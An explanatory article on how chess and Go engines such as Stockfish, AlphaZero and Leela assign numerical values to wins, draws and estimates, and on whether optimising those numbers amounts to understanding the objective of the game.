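# Game engines and the objective of a game: maximising a score versus understanding what winning means

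## How a game engine chooses a move

A game engine is a computer program that plays a game such as chess or Go by searching possible continuations and choosing the move that leads to the best number. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Engines have improved so much since then that the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, say it is almost impossible to rate on a human scale. People decide what a finished game is worth, and the numbers come from them or from a training process they set up. Some conclude that an engine lacks the objective of the game it plays, while others answer that having the objective could only mean maximising the right number. To judge between these views, we need to know something about how a program gets from a position to a move.

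### Positions and the game tree

Most chess engines descend from a design that Claude Shannon drew up while the computers that might run it were still being built, and described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon starts with the position, which includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and some of the game's history. That history covers whether the kings and rooks have moved, which determines who may still castle (a joint move of king and rook); what the last move was, because a special pawn capture called en passant is available for only one turn; and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty of them make a draw.

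A legal move is one that the rules permit in a given position. The game tree starts at the opening position and branches to every position that a legal move can produce, then branches from each of those in the same way. Its branches end at terminal positions, where the game is over. The two most important kinds in chess are checkmate and stalemate. In both, the player to move has no legal move. If that player's king is under attack, the position is checkmate and the player loses. Otherwise it is stalemate and the game is a draw.

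Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and the fifty-move rule forces every game to end. Shannon points out that every position therefore belongs to exactly one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A program could find the class by working backward from the terminal positions. Some games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. A machine with this rule can play Nim perfectly without looking more than one move ahead.

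Nobody has such a rule for chess, and the backward calculation would take far too long. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side, and that a game lasts about 40 moves. That makes 10^120 continuations from the opening position. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one continuation every microsecond would need "over 10^90 years" to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106 years. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical, since it would need about 10^43 entries.

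So the search has to stop at positions where nobody has won yet. An evaluation function then gives each of these positions a number that estimates how good it is. Shannon's example, which he offered as a crude estimate, adds up material (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts a little for weak pawns and adds a little for mobility.

### Minimax

Given numbers at the ends of the search, the engine still needs a way to choose a move now. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function gives the four resulting positions these values, where higher is better for White:

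| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Move A leads to the highest number on the tree, but White does not get to pick it. Black chooses between 3 and −2, and will choose −2. Move B leaves White with 0 at worst. Minimax means choosing the move whose worst outcome, after the opponent's best replies, is highest:

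max( min(3, −2), min(1, 0) ) = max(−2, 0) = 0

The engine plays B. A deeper search works the same way, taking the maximum wherever White moves and the minimum wherever Black does, until each move available now has a single value. The arithmetic is the same whether the four values are estimates of unfinished positions or terminal values, the numbers a program assigns to finished games. It would also be the same if someone had numbered the four positions differently, but the engine might then play A.

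Shannon saw that the plain version was slow and could stop in the middle of an exchange. Searching three moves for each side means evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond each. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting material at that point puts White a queen ahead. To fix both problems, Shannon proposed a "type B" strategy, which follows captures and checks until the position is quiet and skips moves that look pointless.

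### The two families in use

Stockfish belongs to the older family, minimax with pruning. One kind of pruning, called alpha-beta, never changes the answer. If the engine has already found that B is worth 0, and the first reply it examines after A gives −2, it can drop A without looking at the other reply, because Black can already hold A below B. Stockfish also uses pruning that can change the answer. Its user guide describes a search that goes one half-move deeper at each pass, discards branches that look poor, searches doubtful ones to a shallower depth and extends important ones, such as checks. At a nominal depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per position out of the 20 to 40 available. As a result, it misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth. A small neural network, fast enough for an ordinary processor, evaluates the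 positions. For the latest major release, Stockfish 19, the team trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions, after rescoring them with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine of the other family.

That other family uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines repeatedly and averages the values found at their ends. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, gave an early version, and the Go program built on it won a gold medal on the small 9×9 board. In the basic form, as Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, explain, the program plays random moves from a promising position to the end of the game and records the result, so it needs terminal values but no evaluation function. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess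 and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, has a neural network in place of the random moves. For any position the network gives a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and +1, its prediction of the result. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the loop. The search walks down the tree to a position it has not yet evaluated, takes the network's value for it (or the assigned value, if the game is over there), and passes that value back up the path to update the averages. At each step of the walk it follows the move with the highest total of

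Q + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value found so far behind the move, P the network's probability for it, N the number of earlier visits to it, N_parent the number of visits to the position above, and c a constant. KataGo, the Go engine that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes, uses the same formula with c at 1.1. Take a position with 100 visits. A move with an average of 0.30, a probability of 0.10 and 54 visits scores about 0.32. A move with a poorer average of 0.10, but a probability of 0.40 and only 9 visits, scores 0.54 and gets the next visit. When time runs out, the engine plays the most visited move.

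Averaging can work against an opponent who will pick the worst case because the search chooses Black's replies by Black's interests, so most of its visits go to the strong ones. On the small tree above, a plain average gives 0.5 for both A and B. If nine visits in ten go to Black's better reply, A averages −1.5 and B averages 0.1, close to the minimax values of −2 and 0. Coulom's method explicitly moves from an average toward minimax as the number of simulations grows. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in averaging, because a network's errors tend to cancel across a large subtree, while minimax carries the largest error to the top. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose any of their 100 games.

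### How pieces move and who has won

The rules of a game define which moves are legal and, separately, how the game ends and with what result. In the Laws of Chess (2022) of FIDE, the international chess federation, Article 3 covers the first and Article 5 the second. Browne and colleagues make the same division in their formal definition of a game. One function takes a position and a move and returns the next position, and another, the utility function, takes a position and returns a reward for each player. The utility function does not follow from the first function. They write that its values "may be arbitrary", though +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss are typical.

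Shannon's chess program has ten parts. Eight make moves and list the legal ones, a ninth computes the evaluation function, and a master program does the maximising and minimising. A machine with only the first eight can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and could usually give checkmate in four or five moves. In one game, the random side developed a knight on its fourth move while Black's queen was threatening mate, and lost immediately. Shannon published the game to illustrate the "utter purposelessness" of random play. The random player obeys every rule about how pieces move, so whatever makes the full program play for a win must be in the other two parts. There, checkmate appears only as a large number that Shannon assigned to the king.

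The separation is not complete in chess, because the rules of movement forbid players to leave their own king attacked. A program that has only Article 3 can therefore recognise both checkmate and stalemate, by checking whether the side to move has a legal move and whether its king is under attack. It cannot work out that checkmate is a win and stalemate a draw, so someone has to add that information.

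Go also has separate rules for placing stones and for deciding the winner. Under the scoring Wu describes, players get one point for each intersection they occupy or surround at the end, the second player receives a bonus of typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins. The 7.5-point bonus does not follow from the rules about where stones may go.

Engines that learn by themselves still rely on their designers to define the result of a game. AlphaZero began with random play and no human games, and learned its own openings and its own way of evaluating positions. But its designers gave it the rules, which the search uses to produce the position after a move, to detect that a game is over, and to score the finished game. Its network learned to predict those scores, which were the only judgments about good and bad positions that AlphaZero did not have to learn.

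### Two readings of the claim

The statement that engines lack the objective of the game can mean two things, and they need different arguments.

On the first reading, an engine has no objective. It compares numbers and keeps the larger, and every step can be described without mentioning winning. Some configurations do not even compare outcomes. Leela Chess Zero has a mode that evaluates a single position and, without searching, returns the move to which the network gives the highest probability. It is hard to reconcile this reading with Shannon's random player, which is also arithmetic but differs from the full program in a way that is hard to describe without mentioning aims. The full program will give up its queen if checkmate is within its range, and an observer who assumes that it is playing for mate will predict the sacrifice. Even Leela's mode without search plays moves that training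 selected for their results. Anyone who maintains that engines have no objective must therefore require more than the consistent choice of moves by where they lead, such as a wish or awareness. That requirement is respectable, but it makes the claim one about minds, with little connection to chess.

On the second reading, the engine has a formal objective, meaning the quantity it is written or trained to maximise, but does not understand why certain final positions count as winning. The evidence is that the utility function is arbitrary. If the values for a win and a loss were swapped, the engine would search just as thoroughly for moves that get it checkmated. Shannon also noticed that a person can learn a general principle from one or two examples, while a computer needs "an exact and completely explicit characterization" of the situation.

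On this second reading, it is hard to say what an engine would need to understand about winning. Checkmate wins because the rules say so. A child learning chess is told the same thing and accepts it, and Shannon chose the game partly because its goal is sharply defined. If the definition is all there is to understand, an engine that scores finished games correctly is missing nothing. If there is more, such as what the contest is for, understanding it should make a practical difference, most likely in a game whose winning rule has changed or where the programmed rule differs slightly from the one the players had in mind.

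## How checkmate and draws become numbers

A chess engine's search goes through the legal moves in a position one at a time and counts them. If the count stays at zero, the game is over and the program has to give the position a terminal value. Stockfish's search code does this with one test, which separates checkmate from stalemate:

value = −32,000 + n, if the king is in check

value = 0, if it is not

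Here n is the number of half-moves (moves by one player) from the position on the board to the end of the game. The constants come from a 2026 copy of Stockfish's code, which sets the mate value at 32,000 and the draw value at 0.

### One test for two results

The loss has a minus sign because Stockfish scores every position from the viewpoint of the player to move, and in a checkmate that is always the loser. The program reverses the sign at each step back up the tree, so the same checkmate is a large positive number for the player who delivers it.

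In *How does an engine determine mate and stalemate?*, Karman asked other programmers which part of an engine recognises the two endings, and Terje Kirstihagen replied that the search usually does. The evaluation function is not involved, and Stockfish's neural network plays no part in scoring finished positions.

The size of the mate value is arbitrary. The Fruit 2.1 engine sets it to 30,000 in its file *root/src/value.h*, and the chess programming library Pleco sets it to 31,000. Chess Programming Wiki's *Checkmate* calls checkmate the object of the game, but requires only that the loser's score be the worst possible.

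A better reason for setting a draw at zero is symmetry. If a program treats the players symmetrically, a position worth x to White is worth −x to Black. A draw worth the same to both must satisfy x = −x, so x is 0. Chess Programming Wiki's *Score* therefore calls zero the natural draw score, whether the draw comes from stalemate, repetition, the fifty-move rule or a lack of mating material. This reasoning holds only if a draw is equally good for both players, which depends on the contest they are in.

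Stockfish scores stalemate as exactly 0, but a draw by repetition as −1 or +1, depending on how many positions it has searched so far. According to a comment in the code, this avoids "3-fold blindness", presumably a failure to tell one repeating line from another. One unit is about 1/400 of a pawn on the scale that Stockfish shows to users. All draws are equal under the laws of chess, and the programmers added the difference only to help the search.

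### Why quicker mates score higher

The laws do not reward a quick win either. Suppose every checkmate were worth exactly 32,000, and an engine had one move leading to mate in two and another leading to mate in five. The two moves would tie, so the engine might choose the slower one. It could keep making the same kind of choice, always with a forced win available, until the fifty-move rule made the game a draw.

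The term n makes a faster mate score higher than a slower one. Mate in two takes three half-moves, because the winner moves twice and the loser once, so it scores 32,000 − 3 = 31,997. Mate in five takes nine half-moves and scores 31,991. For the losing side, −31,991 is better than −31,997, so an engine that cannot avoid mate delays it as long as possible.

Stockfish also uses these scores to shorten its search. If it has already found the mate worth 31,997, the best possible result from a position four half-moves deep is mate on the next move, worth 32,000 − 5 = 31,995. That is lower, so Stockfish stops searching that branch. Skipping it never changes the value of the best move.

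Stockfish's formal objective therefore differs slightly from the result of the game, since it includes a preference for faster wins that isn't in the rules. The programmers added this preference because an engine that valued all wins equally could fail to win, so a score that doesn't copy the result exactly can serve the purpose of the game better.

### The score of 200 pawns

Stockfish can also learn that a position is won without finding the checkmate. A tablebase is a stored solution to endgames with few pieces, which its makers calculated by working backward from the finished positions. If the search reaches a position that the tablebase lists as won, Stockfish gives it 31,753 minus the number of half-moves needed to get there. The constants and a limit of 246 half-moves on the depth of the search divide the scale into ranges that do not overlap:

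| What the search has found | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| A forced checkmate | 31,754 to 32,000 |
| A forced route to a won tablebase position | 31,507 to 31,753 |
| An estimate of an unfinished position | −31,506 to 31,506 |

The most negative scores represent losses in the same way. The code limits estimates to a set range, so no advantage on the board can score higher than a proven win.

Users see different numbers because Stockfish's output code turns a mate score into a message such as "mate 2" and shows a tablebase win as 200.00 pawns minus 0.01 for each half-move. A score of 199.50 means the engine has found a forced way into a won tablebase position in 50 half-moves, or 25 moves by each side. The developers chose 200 as a recognisable label for a tablebase win, which the usual conversion would show as about 84 pawns.

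Even the ordinary pawn scores now measure the chance of winning rather than a number of pawns. Stockfish's documentation defines a score of 1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, based on games that the engine played against itself at a fixed time limit.

A chess engine can identify a position as won without finding how to finish it. Robert Nurnberg, a Stockfish contributor, wrote in a code change of 24 May 2026 that the engine "often plays trivial endgames badly" in engine championships and fails to find a mate score (reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260524-1220*, 2026). The tables that Stockfish uses give the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which is often not the distance to mate. Nurnberg's patch covers endings such as king and rook against king, where the winner has no pawn to push and no useful capture or sacrifice to make. In these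 endings, the distance in the table is the distance to checkmate, so the program can work out the shortest mate and play it.

Nurnberg complained of the older version's bad play and missing mate scores, but did not say that it had failed to win games it should have won. If it still won, it met the objective in the rules and missed only the goal people had added, winning efficiently. A human watching it shuffle its rook might still have said that it did not understand what it was supposed to do.

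### Three outcomes in AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero uses fewer terminal values: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A win in two moves is worth the same as a win in fifty. The search still somewhat favours finishing the game, because checkmate is worth exactly +1, while the network may predict a slightly lower value for a won position.

The designers also had to assign a value to games that had not ended under the rules. Silver and colleagues stopped any chess training game that exceeded a maximum length and recorded it as a draw, which gave it the same value as a stalemate.

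AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, estimated the probability of winning, which is enough in a game with almost no draws. For chess, Silver and colleagues replaced this with the expected outcome. Write W, D and L for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which add up to 1. The expected outcome is

v = (+1)·W + 0·D + (−1)·L = W − L

Moving this from the scale of −1 to +1 onto a scale of 0 to 1 gives

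(v + 1) / 2 = (W − L + W + D + L) / 2 = W + D/2

AlphaZero counts a draw as half a win, even though one half is not among its terminal values. Leela Chess Zero originally did the same. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a post on the project's website, describes this as an assumption and points out that it makes the evaluation an expected score rather than a probability of winning.

Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In the post's example, the engine gives a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. If a draw counts as half a point, the expected score is 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss has the same expected score. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a position that either side could well win from one that is very likely to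 be drawn.

Stockfish can display three probabilities too, but it calculates them from its single score after the search. The formula for a win is

W = 1 / (1 + exp((a − s) / b))

where s is the score in internal units, and a and b depend on how many pieces are left. The formula for a loss puts −s in place of s, and whatever remains is the probability of a draw. When s equals a, which is the score shown as 1.00, W is exactly one half. A score of 0 always gives a high chance of a draw, from about 94% with every piece on the board to over 99% with few left. The formula has no way to represent a level position in which both sides are likely to win.

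A game from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship shows the difference. According to LCZero, Stockfish scored every position from move 22 onward as 0.0, while Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below one half until move 50. The game was a draw, which is consistent with Stockfish's scores, but one result cannot show that Leela's probabilities were wrong, because they also included a chance of a draw.

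### Order and spacing

The mate value can be 30,000 in one engine and 32,000 in another because minimax uses only the order of the values. Suppose someone replaces every value x at the ends of the tree with f(x), where f is any rule that gives larger results for larger inputs. Then, for any two values x and y,

max( f(x), f(y) ) = f( max(x, y) )

min( f(x), f(y) ) = f( min(x, y) )

Minimax only takes maximums and minimums, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which moves are best. If the search reaches the end of the game on every branch, the scores only have to rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. With a loss scored as 0 and a win as 1, a draw could be scored as 0.01 or 0.99, and the engine would choose from the same set of best moves.

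Real engines only partly meet this condition, because most branches of their search end in estimates. Suppose Stockfish can repeat moves for a draw or play on in a position it scores at −30. If draws score 0, it repeats moves. If someone set draws at −50 and left the estimates alone, it would play on. A draw would still rank between a loss and a win, but the order of the values the search compares would change, because a draw would now rank below the −30 estimate.

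Stockfish's pruning also depends on distances between scores. In less important branches with one half-move left to search, it skips the normal search and looks only at forcing moves if its estimate is more than 776 units below the score it has to beat. If someone multiplied every value by ten and left the 776 alone, positions would keep the same order, but the program would skip the normal search far more often. The theorem covers plain minimax and alpha-beta pruning, but not these shortcuts.

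An averaging search depends on spacing from the start. In the earlier example of a small game tree, move A led to a value of 3 or −2 for White, depending on Black's reply, and move B led to 1 or 0. Raise the 3 to 20. The order of the four values has not changed, so minimax still chooses B. But if nine visits in ten go to Black's better reply, the averages are

A: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 20 = 0.2

B: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

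and A looks better. More searching would correct this, because the share of visits that go to Black's weaker reply would shrink. When the averages stand for real uncertainty about the result, though, more visits need not remove the effect.

Rewarding quick wins is riskier in an engine that averages values than in Stockfish. Suppose a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1 minus 0.001 for each half-move it takes. A certain win in 100 half-moves is worth 0.9. A 95% chance of winning in 10 half-moves, with a 5% chance of losing, is worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the engine would choose it over the certain win. Stockfish's minimax avoids this because it compares a proven mate with other values and never averages it with them.

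A change of units that turns every value x into αx + β, with α above zero, changes every average in the same way, so the best move stays the same. In AlphaZero's search, the constant that controls exploration must also be multiplied by α, or the search will divide its visits among moves differently.

### The value of a draw

This freedom to change units makes it possible to put every scoring system for three results on one scale. Let the values of a loss, a draw and a win be u_L, u_D and u_W, with a win worth more than a loss. Subtract u_L from each and divide by u_W − u_L. A loss becomes 0, a win becomes 1, and a draw becomes

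d = (u_D − u_L) / (u_W − u_L)

The expected score is then

1·W + d·D + 0·L = W + dD

The only remaining choice is d. AlphaZero's values give d = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2. Three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss would give d = 1/3.

The rules about how pieces move cannot supply this number. They determine which positions can follow from which, and, once we know how both players choose their moves, the probabilities W, D and L. Take the two positions that Leela's old single number could not separate, and suppose that an engine can move into either:

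quiet position: 0.114 + 0.886d

sharp position: 0.395 + 0.324d

The two scores are equal at d = 1/2. If d is 0.4, the quiet position scores about 0.47 and the sharp one about 0.52, so the engine should choose the sharp one. If d is 0.6, the scores are about 0.65 and 0.59, and it should choose the quiet one. The board, the legal moves and the probabilities are the same in both cases, so an engine cannot work out which value of d to use from the rules of movement alone.

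One half does have something to recommend it. White's expected score is W + dD and Black's is L + dD, and together they make

W + L + 2dD = 1 − (1 − 2d)D

The two players' expected scores add up to 1, whatever the chance of a draw, only if the value of a draw, d, is 1/2. Any gain for White is then an equal loss for Black, so a program can use one number for both players and take the minimum where Black moves. If d is 1/3, a draw gives the players only two thirds of a point between them, and both may prefer a sharp position to a quiet one. Black's best reply would then not always be the worst one for White, and ordinary minimax would sometimes predict the wrong reply.

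So one half is the only value that treats the players alike and keeps their interests exactly opposed. The organisers of a contest decide whether its scoring should do either, but a draw's worth to a particular player may differ from its score. For a player who must win the last game of a match to take the title, a draw is worth nothing, so d is 0, while for the opponent a draw is as good as a win.

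## How an estimate stands in for the result

Most lines of a search stop before the game is over, so an engine chooses its moves using estimates of the result. How well those moves lead to a good result depends on where the estimates come from and in which positions they are wrong.

### From counted pieces to trained networks

Shannon's evaluation function counted material and made small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. Programmers kept this form for decades and added more corrections. GNU's *9.6.7 Evaluation function* gives a typical list, including mobility, passed pawns, combinations of pieces that tend to produce draws, and a penalty for a king unsheltered by pawns. Each term is somebody's opinion about what tends to win, and a programmer sets its weight.

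AlphaZero's designers replaced those opinions with the results of games. As Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, explain, the program plays a game against itself, scores the final position as z (+1, 0 or −1), and adjusts its network to reduce

(z − v)²

where v is the value the network gives to an earlier position in that game. Suppose ten games pass through almost the same position, and the player to move wins six, draws three and loses one. The value with the smallest total error is the average result, (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. No chess position is worth 0.5 under perfect play, which always leads to a win, a draw or a loss. The number describes how the games went when AlphaZero, at the strength it had then, played itself.

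Stockfish 12, released in 2020, was the first official version with a small neural network, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) write in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network in version 16 learned from the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on human chess heuristics. So the network began by imitating the old estimates, though it could combine them in ways that no programmer had written down. The Stockfish team removed the hand-made evaluation entirely in version 16.1. Newer Stockfish networks learn from positions that Leela has scored, and Leela's own network learns from finished games, so the results of those games now indirectly affect Stockfish's evaluation.

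### What a score of 1.00 means

A trained network's output has no natural unit. Stockfish used to display its scores in pawns, but by 2022 its internal scores no longer had any fixed relation to the value of a pawn (VandeVondele, 2022, *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*). VandeVondele changed the code so that a score of 1.00 means Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against itself, based on test games in which each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Almost all the games that the stronger side fails to win are draws, so a score of 1.00 corresponds to an average of about 0.75 points per game.

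The developers adjust the scale when the engine changes. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) records that in January 2024 they fitted it to about 200 million positions from 3.4 million test games. The engine's internal scores had drifted upward, so the internal score shown as 1.00 rose from 328 to 345. An internal score of 345 would have been shown as 1.05 before the change and 1.00 after it.

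Stockfish's documentation says that faster games produce fewer draws, and that a player with a negative score may still beat a weak opponent. The score therefore describes how a position is likely to turn out for given players at a given time control. It cannot describe the position alone, because a chance of winning strictly between 0 and 1 is possible only if a player may make a mistake.

### Match points decide which changes stay

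When the Stockfish team decides whether to keep a change, it does not ask whether the new scores are truer. It runs the new version against the old one on a testing system called Fishtest and measures the difference in Elo points. Elo is a rating scale on which a difference of D points predicts an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the documentation's example, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It scores 58.5 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo. Top engines draw so often that testers may start games from openings that clearly favour one side. Testers typically need tens of thousands of games for an accurate measurement. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 over version 18. A 44 Elo gain corresponds to about 56 points per 100 games.

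Fishtest, which tests changes to Stockfish by playing games, depends more directly on real results than Stockfish's evaluation function does. But this testing leaves some errors in the evaluation uncorrected. If the evaluation is badly wrong in a kind of position that almost never occurs, correcting it adds almost nothing to the match score. A more accurate evaluation can even fail the test if it takes so long to calculate that the engine searches less deeply.

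### Losses beyond the end of the search

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) described an error, which he called the horizon effect, that no improvement in the terminal values would remove. He traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search. In its usual form, according to Tony Marsland (quoted on Chess Programming Wiki), the program inserts delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss of material beyond the depth it can search.

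Suppose Black can trap White's bishop with a quiet pawn move and capture it on the following turn, and White's program searches four half-moves. If White makes ordinary moves, the search includes both of Black's moves and finds the loss of a bishop, −3. But White can first push a pawn that Black has to capture. Black then traps the bishop on the second move, and the search stops there. The search scores this line as −1 for the lost pawn, so the program gives up the pawn. It still loses the bishop, for a total of −4. Shannon's remedy of following captures to their end does not help, because the capture of the bishop is still two half-moves away when the search stops.

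ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which Black's pawns are bound to capture a white bishop on a4. Any human player can see this, but early programs looked only about three half-moves ahead. In the invented example, searching two half-moves deeper would reveal the full loss of −4, though the program might then find a longer delay. Programmers reduce the problem by extending the search after checks and other forcing moves.

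A program that suffers from the horizon effect may still have exactly the right values for a win and a loss. It plays badly because it cannot look far enough ahead, a problem people have too. The effect is therefore good evidence that an engine's estimates are unreliable, but not that its objective is wrong.

### Fortresses

Deeper search helps much less in a fortress, a position where one side has a large material advantage but no way to make progress. In March 2017 the Penrose Institute, founded by the mathematician Roger Penrose, publicised a position that humans were meant to be able to solve but computers were not. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The institute hoped to learn about human insight by studying the people who solved it.

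*A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* (Friedel, 2017) describes a position so blocked that Black can move only the bishops. White draws by moving the king, mainly on the white squares, and leaving Black's rooks and the white pawn on c6 alone. Yet the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead, and Houdini 5 put Black ahead by 24.91.

Friedel was unimpressed, because an engine playing White would still draw. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, makes the same point and calls the engines' defence flawless. A score can be wrong by 25 pawns without affecting the result, since the engine only has to rank its moves correctly. If it scores every king move as hopeless and capturing a rook as even worse, it moves the king. Friedel admitted that he had not checked whether older engines would take the rook and lose. He preferred a 1912 study by W. Rudolph, in which White is already behind and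 has to sacrifice more material to close the position. He wrote that engines choose the wrong plan there and lose.

Engines also lose points to such errors in ordinary games. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe one such game in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. Leela, using a network they had trained, built a fortress from a lost position and drew with Stockfish. Stockfish gave itself a score of +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave the same position a 76.3% chance of a draw and found the only move that held it. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) recounts a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress in a position that Stockfish considered almost certainly won. That game was drawn after 132 moves, although Stockfish won the match.

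*Technology Shocks* reports that players sometimes doubted engines' judgment of closed positions until neural networks removed almost all of that doubt. These games suggest that some of the doubt was still justified.

Zahavy and colleagues tested engines on 53 positions, made up of fortresses and variations on Penrose's idea:

| Engine and conditions | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, 20 minutes per move | 32% |
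| Stockfish 15, 20 minutes per move | 57% |
| AlphaZero, full training, 100 million simulations | 45% |
| AlphaZero, shorter training, 1 million simulations | 4% |
| The same short training, with some games starting from the test positions | 96% |

Penrose's original position is a draw, but after the shorter training AlphaZero's network predicted a win for White and its search predicted a loss. For the last row of the table, Zahavy and colleagues let the program play against itself from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. When they also varied the starting value of the fifty-move counter, which made the draws easier to discover, it solved all 53 puzzles.

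Zahavy and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental barrier, only the familiar problems of exploring enough possibilities and coping with unfamiliar ones, but a further experiment complicates this. After training on a random two thirds of the positions, the program solved 88% of the rest. When they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of them. It had learned to judge particular kinds of blockade but little of the general idea that extra pieces are worthless if they can never get through. This is better evidence of a gap in understanding than Fritz's score of 31.72, because the program had trained on similar cases and still failed. However, the gap is in recognising which positions will end in a draw, since the program already had the correct value for a draw once one occurred.

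The Stockfish team has found a partial remedy that does not require recognising a blockade. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, changed the engine so that certain endgame scores move toward a draw as the fifty-move counter rises, and named fortresses as one case where this helps. The more recent code that syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quotes reduces an evaluation v to

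v · (1 − n / 212)

where n is the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. With n at 99, one half-move before the limit, the formula still leaves 53% of the original advantage. An evaluation of +7 would fall only to about +3.7. According to the unofficial site Chess Analysis, changes to the search in Stockfish 18 improved its detection of fortresses further.

In a comment below his article, Friedel suggested why nobody had solved the problem completely. He thought it would be easy to program an engine to consider locked positions, but that this would add almost no playing strength, and the time spent checking every position for blockades would cancel any gain. The later drawn games against Leela show that blockades can matter between strong engines, but his argument still holds for positions as contrived as Penrose's. A team that selects changes by match points has little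 reason to correct a score that almost never affects a match.

### Giving away points in Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became known for giving away points when it was far ahead. These moves follow from the rules of Go, though they can look like errors of estimation. The player with more points wins, and winning by 20.5 points is worth no more than winning by half a point.

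One move might give a 97% chance of winning, usually by about 20 points, while another gives a 99% chance, usually by less than one point. A program that maximises its expected margin chooses the first. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so it would choose the second. Strong human players also give up a few points to simplify a won game, because this makes winning more likely.

Other slack moves do not make the win any safer. If twenty moves all win with a probability of about 99%, tiny errors in the estimates can decide which of them the program plays, and nothing in its objective favours the one that keeps the most points. Losing points this way matters only if the estimates are wrong, because a lead of 20 points protects a player who has misjudged part of the board and a lead of half a point does not. People therefore have a practical reason to value the margin even when they care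 only about winning, but a program with reliable estimates needs it much less.

### A network that could not tell one mate from another

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess player that relied on estimates alone. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which gave them about 15 billion scored moves. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to predict these scores. The program predicts a score for every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one without searching any further.

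The largest network, with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Most positions in a new game had never appeared in its training data, so it could not have played this well from memory.

The researchers did not train it on Stockfish's scores in their original form. They converted a score of c hundredths of a pawn into a "win percentage" with a formula from Lichess,

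100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

and sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. A level position comes out at 50%, although a game between strong engines would almost certainly be drawn from there, so the percentage is really an expected score that counts a draw as half a win. A score of 1.00 becomes 59%, well below the 75% or so that Stockfish scores against itself, presumably because the Lichess formula describes weaker players. Anything above about 13 pawns falls into the top bin.

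When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a pawn score. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every such case 100%, so mate in three had the same label as mate in twenty.

The researchers give an example from a game between a smaller version of the network and a human rated 2145. One knight check forced mate in three, and another forced mate in five. The network played the slower one. On its next turn it had no record of its earlier plan, so it might begin a different one. The researchers report that their program sometimes failed to finish games it was overwhelmingly winning, and drew or even lost them, because small chances of a mistake add up. If each move carries a 1% risk of throwing away the win, the total risk is about 10% over 10 moves and 39% over 50.

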